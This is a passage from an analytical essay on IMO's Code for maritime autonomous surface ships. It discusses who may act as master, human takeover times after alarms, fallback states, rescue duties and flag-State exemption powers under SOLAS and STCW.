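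The second rule partly addresses a concern that Elsayed (2023), a ship's captain, raised in *MASS* while IMO was still drafting the Code. Elsayed considered the unsettled role and location of the master a critical safety problem and called for adequate crewing as a precaution. Under the Code, a crew asleep below at least has its master on the same ship, so the ore carrier with a conditionally unattended bridge would keep its master on board.

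Read literally, the rule goes further than its drafters probably intended. It covers "crew or persons on board", and IMO elsewhere lists pilots and maintenance workers among the people who may be on board. A crewless ship that picks up a pilot outside a port would need a master on board as well. That is workable, because a master could board with the pilot and take over from the one ashore, and it could even be an advantage, since a person on board is most useful during the approach to a port. The same requirement seems excessive for a technician who spends an hour on an anchored ship.

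Allowing the master to change during a voyage could alter the job considerably. A conventional master usually commands for weeks. If masters ashore worked eight-hour shifts, a 20-day passage would need 60 shifts and 59 transfers of command. Each master would be awake and well informed, but none would know the ship as well as someone who had lived on it, and a mistake made in one shift could cause an accident in the next. Alternatively, a company could appoint one master for the whole passage, who would sleep at home and receive alerts there. The Code allows either arrangement, since the master should receive alerts "at all times" but need not be on watch.

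The master's clearest personal task under the Code is to approve the voyage plan. An autonomous navigation system that receives a plan should not be able to use or modify it until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. If the software develops the plan itself, it should present it in a form that the master can approve. This applies to both pre-programmed and trained route planners, since each only proposes a route for the master to approve.

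When avoiding another ship, however, the system may depart from the planned route within limits set in advance. It has to alert the master to a larger deviation, but IMO does not say that it must wait for an answer. In the earlier crossing example, own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard and is 2.3 miles off its track when the other ship passes. If the limit is three miles, the system need not tell the master about the encounter, but if it is one mile, the ship would reach it in less than five minutes and the system would have to alert the master. Whoever sets the limit therefore also decides which avoidance manoeuvres the master is told about.

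IMO's working group discussed whether the Code should regulate how a master delegates tasks and duties, and in May 2026 the IMO committee agreed that separate provisions were unnecessary "at this stage". This leaves open, for example, whether the remote operator on watch could approve a new route on the master's behalf if a storm forced a change while the master was asleep.

The lack of provisions could mean that masters may delegate work while staying responsible for it, as is ordinary practice on ships. It could also mean that only the master may do a task that the Code assigns to the master by name. The second reading fits the approval of voyage plans better, since the Code has a separate role of remote operator, which IMO could easily have named there. For most other tasks, letting the master delegate as usual seems reasonable. Some delegations wanted IMO to examine the master's role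 and competence more closely during the experience-building phase, which may produce a clearer answer.

### Who could be the master

In 2017 the Comité Maritime International (CMI), a federation of national maritime law associations, asked its members whether any of three people could be the master of an unmanned ship: the chief remote controller ashore, the chief "pre-programmer", or a designated person responsible only on paper. The Belgian association based its answer, published by CMI (2018), on a statute that defines the master as anyone charged with the control of a vessel or actually in control of it. The Maltese association based its answer on the rules on safe manning, which in its view require the master to be on board. Both answers predate the MASS Code.

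| Candidate | Belgian answer | Maltese answer | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Not asked | Not asked | No, the master should be human |
| Pre-programmer | Hardly, if the work ends before departure | No | Not without means to intervene |
| Remote operator | Possible in principle, with a master's certificates | No | Yes, if qualified and nobody is on board |
| Company officer responsible on paper | No | No | Not without means to intervene |

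**The algorithm.** A supporter of letting an algorithm serve as master could borrow an argument from the Belgian answer, which treats the rules on crews as a means to safety. According to that answer, the drafters of UNCLOS did not write article 94 to protect seafarers' jobs, so an unmanned ship is compatible with the article's purpose if it is at least as safe as a manned one. If this reasoning justifies sailing without a crew, perhaps it also justifies sailing without a human master.

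It works less well for the master, who serves purposes other than safety. A flag State needs a person over whom it can exercise jurisdiction, and other ships and rescue services need someone who can commit the ship to a course of action. Software might pass an examination in navigation, but it could not meet these needs unless States gave it legal status. The MASS Code takes no step toward doing so.

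The programmer in the Belgian answer is the person who enters the destination and routing options before departure. It is hard to regard this person as in control during the voyage. An engineer who wrote the collision-avoidance software has influenced more of the ship's decisions, for example by setting the angle that separates a head-on encounter from a crossing. But the engineer made those choices years in advance, does not know that the ship is now approaching a fishing fleet, and has no authority to order it to turn away, and so does not command the ship.

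Belgium's definition of the master suits a fully autonomous ship because it covers a person who is charged with control as well as one who exercises it. A qualified remote operator who waits for an alarm could therefore be the master even while software steers. However, Belgian law at the time also required the master to be on board when the ship entered or left a port, so a remote operator would have had to hand over to another master then. The UK government's proposal for a "MASS master" likewise separates command from physical location.

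Most remote operators would not be masters. An operator who watches the radar picture for a few hours does the work of an officer of the watch, and the master could be a more senior person at the same centre. Steering the ship with a joystick would not by itself make an operator its commander, just as a helmsman does not command a conventional ship.

The Belgian answer warns against appointing a master "simply to have a scapegoat". IMO's requirement that the master have the means to intervene rules out a master in name only. But the wording of the Code may still allow a fleet manager with a master's certificate, a laptop and a button that stops the ship. SOLAS and the ISM Code protect the master against the company on the assumption that they are different people. If the same person is in charge of both the schedule and the ship, there is no separate master to refuse the company's demands.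 A flag State would do well to prohibit one person from holding both roles.

The national answers differ partly because they depend on domestic definitions written for other purposes. In *Unmanned Ships*, the Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand (MLAANZ) was uncertain whether an unmanned cargo ship would even count as a "vessel" under Australian law.

Carey (2017) predicted instead that the traditional role of the shipmaster would disappear and its legal duties and liabilities would pass to various other actors. On paper, IMO has so far done the opposite and concentrated responsibility in one person. But the work may well be split up as Carey expected, with a planner choosing the route, an operator monitoring three ships and a contractor updating the software. The master could then be responsible for a ship that other people and programs run almost entirely.

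### Decisions that nobody reviews

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) analyses an IMO draft that defined autonomous systems by the absence of human intervention but also required human oversight and control. Friedman sees this as a contradiction and doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under such rules.

The two requirements are easier to reconcile if responsibility is separated from decision-making. A function can be autonomous, with software deciding each action, while a master remains responsible for letting the software decide and has the means to stop it. Friedman's doubt would be justified if an Administration read "oversight" as a duty to check every action before the ship carries it out.

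Nobody could do that for every calculation. Jose and colleagues' planner runs 17,280 times a day, and Patil and colleagues' program can run 864,000 times. Most of these runs only confirm the present course, so counting manoeuvres makes more sense. The *Suzaku*'s 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres would come about every 22 minutes, even spread over a full 40 hours.

Ships move slowly enough for a person to review many of these manoeuvres in advance. In the crossing example, 17 minutes remain before the collision, so an alert master has plenty of time to look at a chart and approve a turn. The greater obstacle is how often the manoeuvres occur, because a master who approved a turn every 22 minutes could never sleep and would in effect be keeping the watch. Reviewing the manoeuvres afterwards is more realistic. At a minute each, all 107 would take less than two hours, and the master could concentrate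 on the closest passes. The Code allows for this because it asks that people be able to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate".

A conventional master also answers for decisions that someone else made during the night, so a master can be responsible for a decision without having approved it in advance. But the conventional master knows the officer, gives standing orders, asks for explanations in the morning and can take an unreliable officer off the watch. If the master of an autonomous ship cannot change the passing distance, does not know how the software behaves in fog and needs the company's consent to suspend it, that master has little means of controlling the decisions he or she answers for.

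The obvious remedy is to give the master an equivalent of standing orders. A master who dislikes passing other ships at half a mile should be able to set a minimum of two miles on the open sea, or require a call when visibility falls below five miles. An owner may object that each change creates a system the Administration has not approved. The developer can avoid this by testing a range of settings in advance and letting the master choose within it. The range should exclude settings so cautious that they would confuse other crews.

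With a pre-programmed planner, the master can predict the effect of setting a larger passing distance, at least in simple encounters. A trained network may have no setting for passing distance, because the distance it keeps results from its training. A separate program that rejects close passes could provide one. Without such a program, the master's main choice would be whether to use the network or switch it off, which is a crude form of command.

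An owner who locked the settings so that the master could not order a wider berth might also breach SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which bars any "person" from restricting certain decisions by the master. The software is not a person, but the owner who had it installed is, so a rule about human pressure could also apply to a technical restriction. This argument is untested, and it would apply only where the master judged the wider berth necessary for safety of life or the marine environment.

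### One master for several ships

IMO allows only one master per ship at a time, but the provisions on the master do not say whether one person may command several ships. Owners have a strong incentive to give one master several ships, since a master working from an office could in principle look after a whole fleet.

UNCLOS requires each ship to be in the charge of "a master", but does not clearly require each ship to have its own. The rule that a ship with people on board must also have its master on board sets a firmer limit. Under it, one master can command several ships only if at most one of them has people on board. If a repair team boards a second ship, that ship needs another master.

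The Code's provisions on emergencies are the best argument against letting one master command several ships. Under these provisions, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds and keep it until the emergency is over. A master dealing with a fire on one ship cannot easily take control of another. Suppose each ship independently needs the master's undivided attention for an average of one hour a day. With two ships, both need it at once for about two and a half minutes a day. With six ships, at least two need it at once for 34 minutes a day, and with ten, for an hour and a half.

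These figures are optimistic because the ships' problems are often related. One storm, faulty update or failed satellite link can affect several ships at once. IMO seems to have had this in mind when it classified abnormal conditions that concern more than one ship as alarms, which need immediate attention.

Shared command is easier to defend if each ship has its own remote operator on watch. The master would then resemble a conventional master with several officers, and would have to choose between ships only when two needed the master's decision at once. Shared command is hardest to defend when the master is also the only person who would respond to a problem. An Administration could allow a small number of ships in open water, with a second qualified master ready to take command of one of them. The transfer would have to happen before a problem became urgent.

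Two ships under the same master may also meet. One must give way and the other must stand on, and after a collision each would have to assist the other. A single master might coordinate the ships better than two strangers could, but would have to judge the encounter for both ships when a delay by one endangers the other.

### People in distress

The duty to help people in distress is harder for a crewless ship to meet than the demands of ordinary navigation. Under article 98 of UNCLOS, flag States must require masters to assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Under the 2002 text of SOLAS regulation V/33, a master whose ship is in a position to help must proceed "with all speed" on receiving a distress signal from any source. If the ship does not go, the master must record the reason in the log and inform the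 rescue service.

The exception applies if "the ship" is unable to go or "considers it unreasonable or unnecessary" in the circumstances. This makes more sense if the master makes the judgement, because the same sentence requires the master to record the reason. If a program turns the request down and the master learns of it an hour later, the master can report the program's calculation but had no reason of his or her own at the time. A supporter of automation could argue, as with Rule 5 of COLREG, that a duty or judgement assigned to the ship leaves room for software. Malta's statute removes the doubt by making the exception depend on what the master considers, and a master who fails to go without an excuse can face up to two years in prison.

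Software can still do a good deal of the work:

| Part of the duty | What software and equipment can do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the signal | Receive it, calculate the time to reach the people, and turn towards them | Whether there is a good reason not to go |
| Coordinating the rescue | Send the ship's position and capabilities | What to offer when the rescue service consults the master |
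| Searching and approaching | Scan the water, light the area, shelter a boat from the waves | How close the ship can safely come to people in the water |
| Recovering people | Lower a raft, net or ladder | Whether an attempt is more dangerous than waiting for another ship |
| Caring for survivors | Provide heat, water and a link to shore | What medical help they need and where they should land |

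By default, the law requires a ship to go to people in distress, so the best division of labour would let software turn the ship towards them at once but leave any decision to decline to the master. The company could set this out in the ship-specific rescue plan that IMO expects, and the master could approve the emergency departure from the route before the voyage. The ship would then lose no time while the master wakes up. At 15 knots, it would cover two and a half nautical miles in ten minutes.

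Rescuing people is harder for a crewless ship than reaching them. Suppose a yacht sinks 30 miles from a crewless cargo ship, and the nearest crewed ship is 45 miles away. At 15 knots, the crewless ship arrives after two hours and the crewed ship after three. Nobody on the crewless ship can climb down to an unconscious swimmer or tie a rope around a child. Its propeller is a danger to anyone nearby, and a person weakened by cold may be unable to hold on to a ladder. But the ship could drop rafts, keep the survivors in view and guide the crewed ship to them. In cold water, getting this help an hour sooner can save lives.

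The CMI questionnaire asked whether an unmanned ship could use its lack of crew as an excuse for not going to help. The Belgian answer suggests that it could, because the duty must mean useful assistance and a ship cannot be liable for failing to give help it is unable to give. This is sensible, but a ship may be useful without being able to lift anyone from the water, as the example shows. The excuse should therefore cover only the kinds of help that the ship cannot give.

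A master may refuse to take a crewed ship into a storm if this would seriously endanger the people on board. If the ship is empty, the only grounds left for refusing are serious danger to the ship itself or to others. A crewless ship may therefore have to go where a crewed ship could lawfully refuse to go, even though it can do less when it arrives.

Malta also accepts the excuse, but adds that the authorities might refuse to register unmanned ships because they cannot assist. Registration is a better time to raise the question. Once a ship is at sea without rescue equipment, its master may truthfully say that it cannot help, but the owner chose to order it that way. If many owners did the same, fewer ships would be able to rescue people in distress on routes where crewless ships were common.

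Chapter 21 of IMO's MASS Code goes further than the Belgian answer. Rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew. The ship should be able to accommodate the people it retrieves until they reach a place of safety, and provide them with information and a way to communicate with the remote operations centre. On a ship designed without cabins, this means providing space, heat, food and toilets for people who may be aboard for days. The Code doesn't specify how many people the ship should be able to accommodate, so an Administration would have to decide whether, for example, a shelter for six is enough on a route where boats with 100 people sometimes sink.

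The chapter also conflicts with the rule that the master should be on board if anyone else is. Survivors are "persons on board" in the ordinary sense, but a master ashore cannot join them in mid-ocean, and the link to the remote operations centre makes sense mainly because the ship may have no crew. If the rule covered survivors, a crewless ship would breach the Code by completing a rescue, so the rule must concern only people whom the owner plans to have on board.

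Because chapter 21 is in Part III, an Administration may waive it when approving a ship, but the waiver would not release the master from SOLAS. A master ashore would still have to send the ship to people in the water, even though the ship would have no equipment for getting them out.

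## Calling a human only in an emergency

When a human is called only in an emergency, software navigates the ship alone and alerts a person if it detects that it can no longer handle the situation. Until then, that person has no duty to follow what the ship is doing. IMO expects the master of an autonomous ship to have the means to intervene, but a master who is asleep or busy with another ship can use them only after an alarm.

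The software therefore has to recognise the situations that are too difficult for it, which is hard because it may misinterpret them. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists four ways a problem can lead to action. In three, the system detects the problem, and the operator accepts its solution, rejects it, or receives none. In the fourth, only the operator notices the problem. A person who waits for an alarm can help only in the first three cases.

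### Override, takeover and fallback

Several terms for what happens when automation reaches its limits are easy to mix up. IMO's MASS Code describes every term in the table except "takeover", which researchers use in slightly different ways. Here it means the whole process from the alarm until a person is in effective control.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system has left the conditions it was designed for, but the ship is still within its operational envelope | A camera fails and the others cover for it |
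| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope | The ship slows down and alerts the operator |
| Override | Taking control of a function from the system that is operating it | The operator presses a button and steers |
| Takeover | Everything from the alarm to effective human control | The operator wakes, studies the traffic, overrides the system and turns the ship |
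| Contingency plan | Actions for a ship that has gone beyond its fallback state as well | The engine fails, the ship drifts towards rocks, and the operator calls a tug |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The ship keeps full speed in fog that its software has not detected |

Under paragraph 16.5 of the Code, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate and independent of that system, and should allow people to take control immediately. Overriding the system can take a second, but a takeover can take many minutes because the person must first work out what to order.

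### Two readings of "able and prepared"

Paragraph 8.7 of the Code contains the main provisions on the person who takes over. The crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it "if required". They should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

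Read strictly, these provisions rule out calling a human only in an emergency. An officer asleep in a cabin is not prepared to navigate, and nobody can supervise a system while doing something else. IMO also lists human oversight and control among the objectives of the Code. An immediate override seems to have little purpose if the person who would use it needs several minutes to arrive.

Supporters of an on-call arrangement can cite the same paragraphs in reply. IMO asks that people be able to supervise, which is a weaker demand than continuous supervision. The provision on ample time is their strongest support. Someone who has been following the traffic already has situational awareness, so a rule that gives people time to establish it must cover people who start without it. Paragraph 13.4.3 also supports them, because it provides for people to take control when an emergency alarm sounds.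 The word "immediately" describes the override equipment. Under the chapter on software, people need only be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption".

The permissive reading fits the text better, but under it a person on call satisfies the Code only if the alarm comes early enough for that person, possibly woken from deep sleep, to understand the situation and act. "Without risk" cannot be meant literally, since even a handover between two alert officers carries some risk. It is more sensible to require that the takeover add no more risk than a handover on a conventional ship. The Code does not specify how early the alarm must come, so the Administration has to ask the applicant for a figure and for evidence that people can take over in that time. The separate STCW duty to be present on the bridge would still apply.

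### Less than six minutes

In the earlier crossing example, two ships at 15 knots approach each other at 21.2 knots. Suppose the software tracks the other ship but cannot decide what to do, and raises the alarm when the other ship is two miles away. Somebody then has 5.7 minutes before the ships collide to wake up or put other work aside, reach the controls, understand the traffic, choose a manoeuvre and turn a large ship.

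Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they need, after an officer calls them, to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. Such a call resembles an alarm from an autonomous ship, because the master has not been navigating and may not know the reason for it. The masters' estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest estimate for an emergency was ten minutes, and more experienced masters did not give shorter times.

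For the most stressful call they could remember, the masters reported taking an average of 3.1 minutes to arrive and understand the situation, and having an average of 8.1 minutes to act. In the crossing example, an alarm at 2.9 miles would give the master 8.1 minutes. These averages do not show how many masters had less time than they needed, although the margin between them looks comfortable.

The masters gave these figures from memory, and only 37 of them answered every question. The figures also come from ships where an officer kept navigating while the master climbed the stairs. On an autonomous ship whose software has reached its limit, those three minutes may pass with nobody in effective control.

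The next table applies these times to the crossing, assuming that the person orders a 60-degree turn to starboard and that the ship turns at a steady 30 degrees a minute without losing speed. An operator already at the controls gives the order one minute after the alarm. The average master gives it after 3.6 minutes, including half a minute to choose the manoeuvre, and the slowest after 10.5 minutes.

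| Distance apart at the alarm (miles) | Time to collision (minutes) | Passing distance, order after 1 minute (miles) | Order after 3.6 minutes | Order after 10.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Collision |
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | Collision |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Collision |

If the alarm sounds at two miles, the average master's ship passes about 300 metres behind the other ship. That distance is measured between the ships' centres, and each ship may be 300 metres long, so few mariners would call it a successful takeover. An alarm at six miles gives even the slowest master enough time to avoid a collision, although the ships still pass less than a mile apart.

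Setting every alarm to six miles would lead to more unnecessary calls. At that distance the ships are 17 minutes from collision, so the other ship may still turn, and the software may still work out what to do. The earlier the software has to predict that it will need help, the more often it will be wrong, and each unnecessary call wakes somebody or takes an operator away from another ship.

### Remote operators and several ships

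A remote operator at a desk does not have to get to the bridge, but still needs time to understand the traffic. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This figure is best treated as a lower limit for someone who is awake and already in front of the right screen. In 20 seconds, the ships in the crossing example get 0.12 miles closer, which matters much more when they are half a mile apart than when they are six miles apart.

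*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 navigators and gamers in simulated emergencies. They monitored one or three vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes before a critical event, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it, with or without a decision support system. Each participant did this twice, first with automation that detected the event and handed over control, and then having to notice the event themselves.

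Participants did worse with three vessels than with one, when they had little time, and when they had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. This does not show that gamers could command ships, because a minute of simulated intervention tests only a small part of a navigator's skill. The experiment had 32 participants, and its five factors, with two values each, make 32 combinations. The results are therefore more useful for estimating the general effect of each factor than for predicting how a tired operator with three ships and 20 seconds would do.

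The result for three vessels matters because owners save most when one person looks after several ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports no known published demonstration of one operator acceptably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. Ocean Infinity's operators already oversee several small vessels at once, as Haagensen describes, but a company's practice is weak evidence of safety unless the company publishes how often its operators intervene too late.

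In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships from a prototype shore station. The results suggest that limits of human perception can cause difficulties even when every technical component is reliable. Six participants are too few to measure how common these difficulties are.

### Boredom and lost practice

People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom needs them, because their attention drifts. Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of passive monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly encouraging for a watch kept from shore, but 30 minutes is an eighth of an ordinary four-hour watch, and participants in an experiment expect something to happen.

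A person on call avoids this boredom by not watching, but starts the emergency without knowing which ships are nearby, what they have been doing or what the software has already tried. A supervisor who has been half attentive for three hours may still remember that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly.

Loss of skill affects both arrangements. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators to each oversee several ships on long ocean passages and, once the automation is mature, to intervene so rarely that they lose skills and "ship sense". This is a prediction, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose each ship needs help 20 times a year, and six operators share responsibility for three ships. Each operator then handles ten calls a year. The *Suzaku* recorded one avoidance manoeuvre every 22 minutes, and at that rate an officer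 would get as much practice in a single watch. The operator's ten cases would also be harder, because they are the ones the software could not handle.

Under the MASS Code, remote operators should train and take part in drills, which can replace some of the missing practice. But the Code also lets an Administration treat experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to sea service when it renews a certificate. If the Administration counts hours spent waiting for an alarm, an operator could keep a certificate for years while hardly navigating, and the lack of practice could be harder to see. It would be better to count only time spent controlling or actively supervising a ship or practising in a simulator.

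### A ship that stops in a traffic lane

A fallback state is supposed to protect the ship until a person takes over. Under paragraph 8.4 of the Code, the designers should assess the state's risks in advance and be able to test it. The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state. If the risks are high enough, the ship should have a second, independent fallback state ready throughout normal operation.

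The simplest fallback is to stop. This is often reasonable in an empty ocean, but in the one-way lane of a traffic separation scheme it can create the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose the cargo ship is sailing along such a lane at 15 knots, with another ship one mile behind at the same speed. If the software's confidence falls too low and it slows the cargo ship steadily to a halt over two miles, stopping takes 16 minutes. The ship behind would catch up after about 11 minutes if it did nothing, so it has to move aside, perhaps into the path of a third ship that is overtaking it.

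The ship could instead slow to a moderate speed and stay in the lane, or leave the lane and stop outside it. To leave, the software must find a gap in the traffic, which may be the task it has just failed at. IMO provides for owners to record the order in which the ship should try its fallback states. But the best order depends on the traffic at the time, so choosing a fallback is a navigational decision that somebody has to make in advance or leave to software.

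The stopped ship might show the two red lights of a vessel not under command, which would oblige other power-driven vessels to keep clear. COLREG reserves this status for vessels that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of an exceptional circumstance. An owner who plans to use it whenever the software cannot interpret the traffic would be claiming a privilege over conventional ships, which IMO states autonomous ships do not have. If the software can no longer avoid other vessels, the ship should still show the lights, because otherwise their crews will expect it to give way. An Administration should treat this as a last resort.

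### Losing the link near the shore

The effect of losing the link to shore depends on whether a person or software was navigating. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025) covers inland vessels that an operator steers from shore. If all data connections fail, such a vessel will probably keep moving ahead and turning with nobody in control. The paper assumes that a person on board who is away from the wheelhouse needs at least three minutes to regain control. In three minutes, a ship at 15 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile.

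They conclude that a competent person must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can switch by itself to an autonomous mode that keeps it in a safe position or on a safe track. They do not accept a track pilot, which steers along a set line, as such a mode if it cannot detect and avoid other vessels and obstacles. The standard is for rivers and canals, where the banks are close, but land is also close on a coastal approach.

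A fully autonomous ship has an advantage when the link fails, because it normally navigates without one. But if its only human help is ashore, it loses that help. IMO expects the ship to notify operators when it enters a fallback state, but the message cannot arrive without a link. The remote operations centre therefore has to treat silence from the ship as an alarm, although its staff can do little except warn other ships and the coastguard.

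Suppose the link fails while the ship is heading towards the coast at 15 knots. The approved route turns away in one mile, and there are rocks two miles ahead. A fallback that holds course and speed until the link returns would put the ship on the rocks in eight minutes. Stopping would be little better if the ship needs nearly two miles to do it. If the navigation system is working, the best choice is to continue along the approved route. If the fault that cut the link also disabled the radar, the ship should slow down and turn back towards the water it has just crossed safely, as long as no other ship is in the way.

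The Code allows for this kind of distinction. Connectivity should survive any single failure, and the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary" if the link is lost or performs badly. The risk assessment should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The Code is stricter after a security incident, when the ship should enter an appropriate fallback state and maintain it until secure communication and control are restored. Near a coast, an owner needs a fallback state that the ship can maintain for hours without drifting ashore, which stopping the engine alone does not provide.

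### A fault that the software does not notice

All the alerts about the ship that IMO lists in paragraph 13.4 require something on board to detect a problem first. They cover entry into a fallback state, failure to reach one, equipment failures that increase the risk, and a critical system about to exceed its design limits. The last can give the earliest warning, but only if the system measures its own limits correctly.

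Suppose the operational envelope allows no more than ten vessels within six miles. Salt has covered the cameras on one side of the ship, which is approaching 14 small fishing boats that have no AIS and are hard to detect by radar. The software detects only six of them, so the fault makes the ship appear to be well within its envelope. The ship keeps its speed, and the software neither calls a human nor starts the fallback state.

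Independent sensors help if they fail in different ways. A second camera beside the first will collect the same salt, but a program that checks the sharpness of each image might detect the blur directly. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes a fast monitor that compares the camera image with earlier experience and raises an alert when the scene is unusual. The monitor has had only small tests at sea. It could probably flag a burning ship, but it might accept a blurred image of apparently empty water as normal.

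Designers can also make the software call for help more readily. Suppose a ship meets 20 situations a year that its software cannot handle, and the software recognises 95% of them. It would call for help in 19 and fail to call in one. At the *Suzaku*'s rate, a ship that spends 6,000 hours a year at sea would make about 16,000 ordinary avoidance manoeuvres. If the software wrongly called for help in 1% of those, it would make 160 unnecessary calls a year. Nearly nine out of ten calls would then be false, and people would be tempted to assume that the next one was false too.

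The designers may also leave a situation off the list of alarm conditions. Some of the masters whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed named a fire on board as their most stressful call, but had not mentioned fire when asked why they are usually called. If designers build the list by asking mariners what normally goes wrong, they may omit the rare events in which human help is most needed.

### What could make a takeover safer

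*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes letting software make the ship safer while the person is still waking up. After an alert, an image-and-text model either chooses one cautious path from a set that other software has already checked for open water, or keeps the vessel where it is. The model cannot change the voyage plan.

On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in less than ten seconds retained most of the slower models' scene understanding. A ten-second delay would use up only 0.06 miles in the crossing example. The system's choices agreed with human judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and it kept the vessel farther from fires. These results are good evidence for small vessels in harbours, but weaker evidence for a loaded freighter, which cannot hold its position at will and needs minutes to carry out the model's choice.

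Better alarms could also save time. In the most stressful calls that Wróbel and colleagues asked about, the officer's handover was effective in 27 of 37 cases, while the bridge's messages and alarms were effective in 18 and ineffective in 11. An officer can tell the master what has happened, what he or she has already done and what remains uncertain. Software could give a similar briefing, with a short replay of the last few minutes. This would be in line with the Code, under which alerts should contain enough information for an operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Veitch and colleagues also found that people did worse without decision support, which supports the idea, but neither their study nor the one by Wróbel and colleagues compared a software briefing with an officer's.

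Schipper and Hijdra recommend three independent data channels for the link, the level of redundancy they observed in use. Any two should carry everything the operator needs, and one alone should carry the essentials for a short time. If only one is left, remote navigation should end. If each channel were unavailable 1% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would be unavailable together only one millionth of the time. That figure would not hold if the channels shared an antenna mast or power supply.

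They also want a formal procedure for every handover, and a second person to help during an emergency. To check such procedures, they examined five months of data from a freighter on the Rhine, covering 14 handovers and about seven hours of remote control. They set aside six handovers as brief tests and found no sign of a navigational emergency around the other eight. The supplier's procedure was to idle the engines and centre the rudder before a handover. The data therefore support planned handovers in quiet conditions, but an emergency alarm may come when the ship cannot safely coast.

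An Administration could collect the most useful missing evidence fairly easily by requiring unannounced drills at all hours, including while the operator is asleep or dealing with another ship, and measuring the time from the alarm to a sensible order. By the same rule as for voyages without an accident, 60 drills in a row without a late response would show with 95% confidence that no more than about one response in 20 is late. The owner should then set the alarm distance according to the slowest responses, because an average can look acceptable even if one master needs ten minutes. If the software cannot give that much warning in a particular stretch of water, someone has to be on watch before the ship enters it.

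## What a flag State may permit today

An owner whose drills show that help always arrives in time still needs the flag State's permission to leave the bridge empty. SOLAS, STCW and COLREG bind the flag State itself, so it can release a ship from one of their rules only where that treaty gives it the power to do so. The MASS Code is non-mandatory and cannot add to those powers.

A State has three ways to accommodate a ship that does not fit the rules. It can use a power in the treaty to grant a particular ship an exemption, which releases the ship from a rule, or an equivalent, which lets the ship meet the rule by other means. It can interpret the treaty's existing words to cover the ship, though a court or another State may read them differently. Or it can join other States in amending the treaty, which takes years.

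### SOLAS

Regulation I/4 does not let an Administration exempt an autonomous ship in regular service from the navigation rules in chapter V. It allows exemptions for a ship with "features of a novel kind" if the ordinary rules would seriously impede research into them, but only from the chapters on construction, fire protection, life-saving appliances and radio. Another part of the regulation allows wider exemptions, but only for a single exceptional voyage.

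SOLAS regulation I/5, on equivalents, allows the Administration to accept a substitute for a required fitting, appliance or other provision in the ship if the substitute is at least as effective. An owner could rely on this to fit cameras instead of the required bridge windows. It is much harder to present software as the equivalent of a qualified helmsman, because the regulation mainly covers things that a ship carries.

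Chapter V has its own exemption power in regulation V/3, under which an Administration may grant an individual ship a partial or conditional exemption if the voyage makes full application of the chapter unreasonable or unnecessary. The Administration must consider the ship's distance from shore, the length and nature of the voyage, the absence of navigational hazards, and the effect on the safety of all other ships. A short, sheltered ferry route fits these conditions well. The ore carrier in the Polaris study would have a weaker case because an ocean passage, though it may have few hazards, is long and far from shore.

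SOLAS is more flexible on crew numbers. Regulation V/14 requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned" and leaves the number to the Administration, which records it in a minimum safe manning document. An Administration could read this to allow nobody on board if enough qualified people work ashore. The MASS Code supports that reading, since IMO expects the document to state whether crew on board or remote operators fill each post. But regulation V/14 does not exempt anyone from the watchkeeping rules in STCW.

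### STCW

Two of the exceptions in STCW are of little use for an empty bridge. Article VIII lets an Administration, in cases of exceptional necessity, allow a seafarer to serve for up to six months in a post without the required certificate, but this only replaces one person with another. Article IX permits different training arrangements, including shipboard organisation adapted to technical developments, if they are at least as safe. It measures equivalence by seagoing service, knowledge and efficiency, which are qualities of a crew, although an owner could argue that an unattended bridge is a form of shipboard organisation.

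Regulation I/13, on trials, is the best legal route to an empty bridge at present. A trial lasts for a limited period and may use automated systems. Because the regulation provides that the other regulations do not prevent such trials, it can displace even the officer's duty to be present on the bridge. The flag State has four main obligations:

- It must be satisfied that the trial is at least as safe as the normal arrangement.
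- It must send the details to IMO at least six months before the trial begins.
- It must keep its ships from running the trial in the waters of any coastal State that has objected.
- It must report the results.

If the results are good, the Administration may let the ships continue indefinitely, until the Maritime Safety Committee decides whether to amend STCW.

The ore carrier could use this option. If its flag State notified IMO in early December 2026, the trial could start in June 2027. If a coastal State along the ship's route objected, the officers would have to return to the bridge in that State's waters. This would make little difference to the owner, because the crew would probably navigate near a coast anyway.

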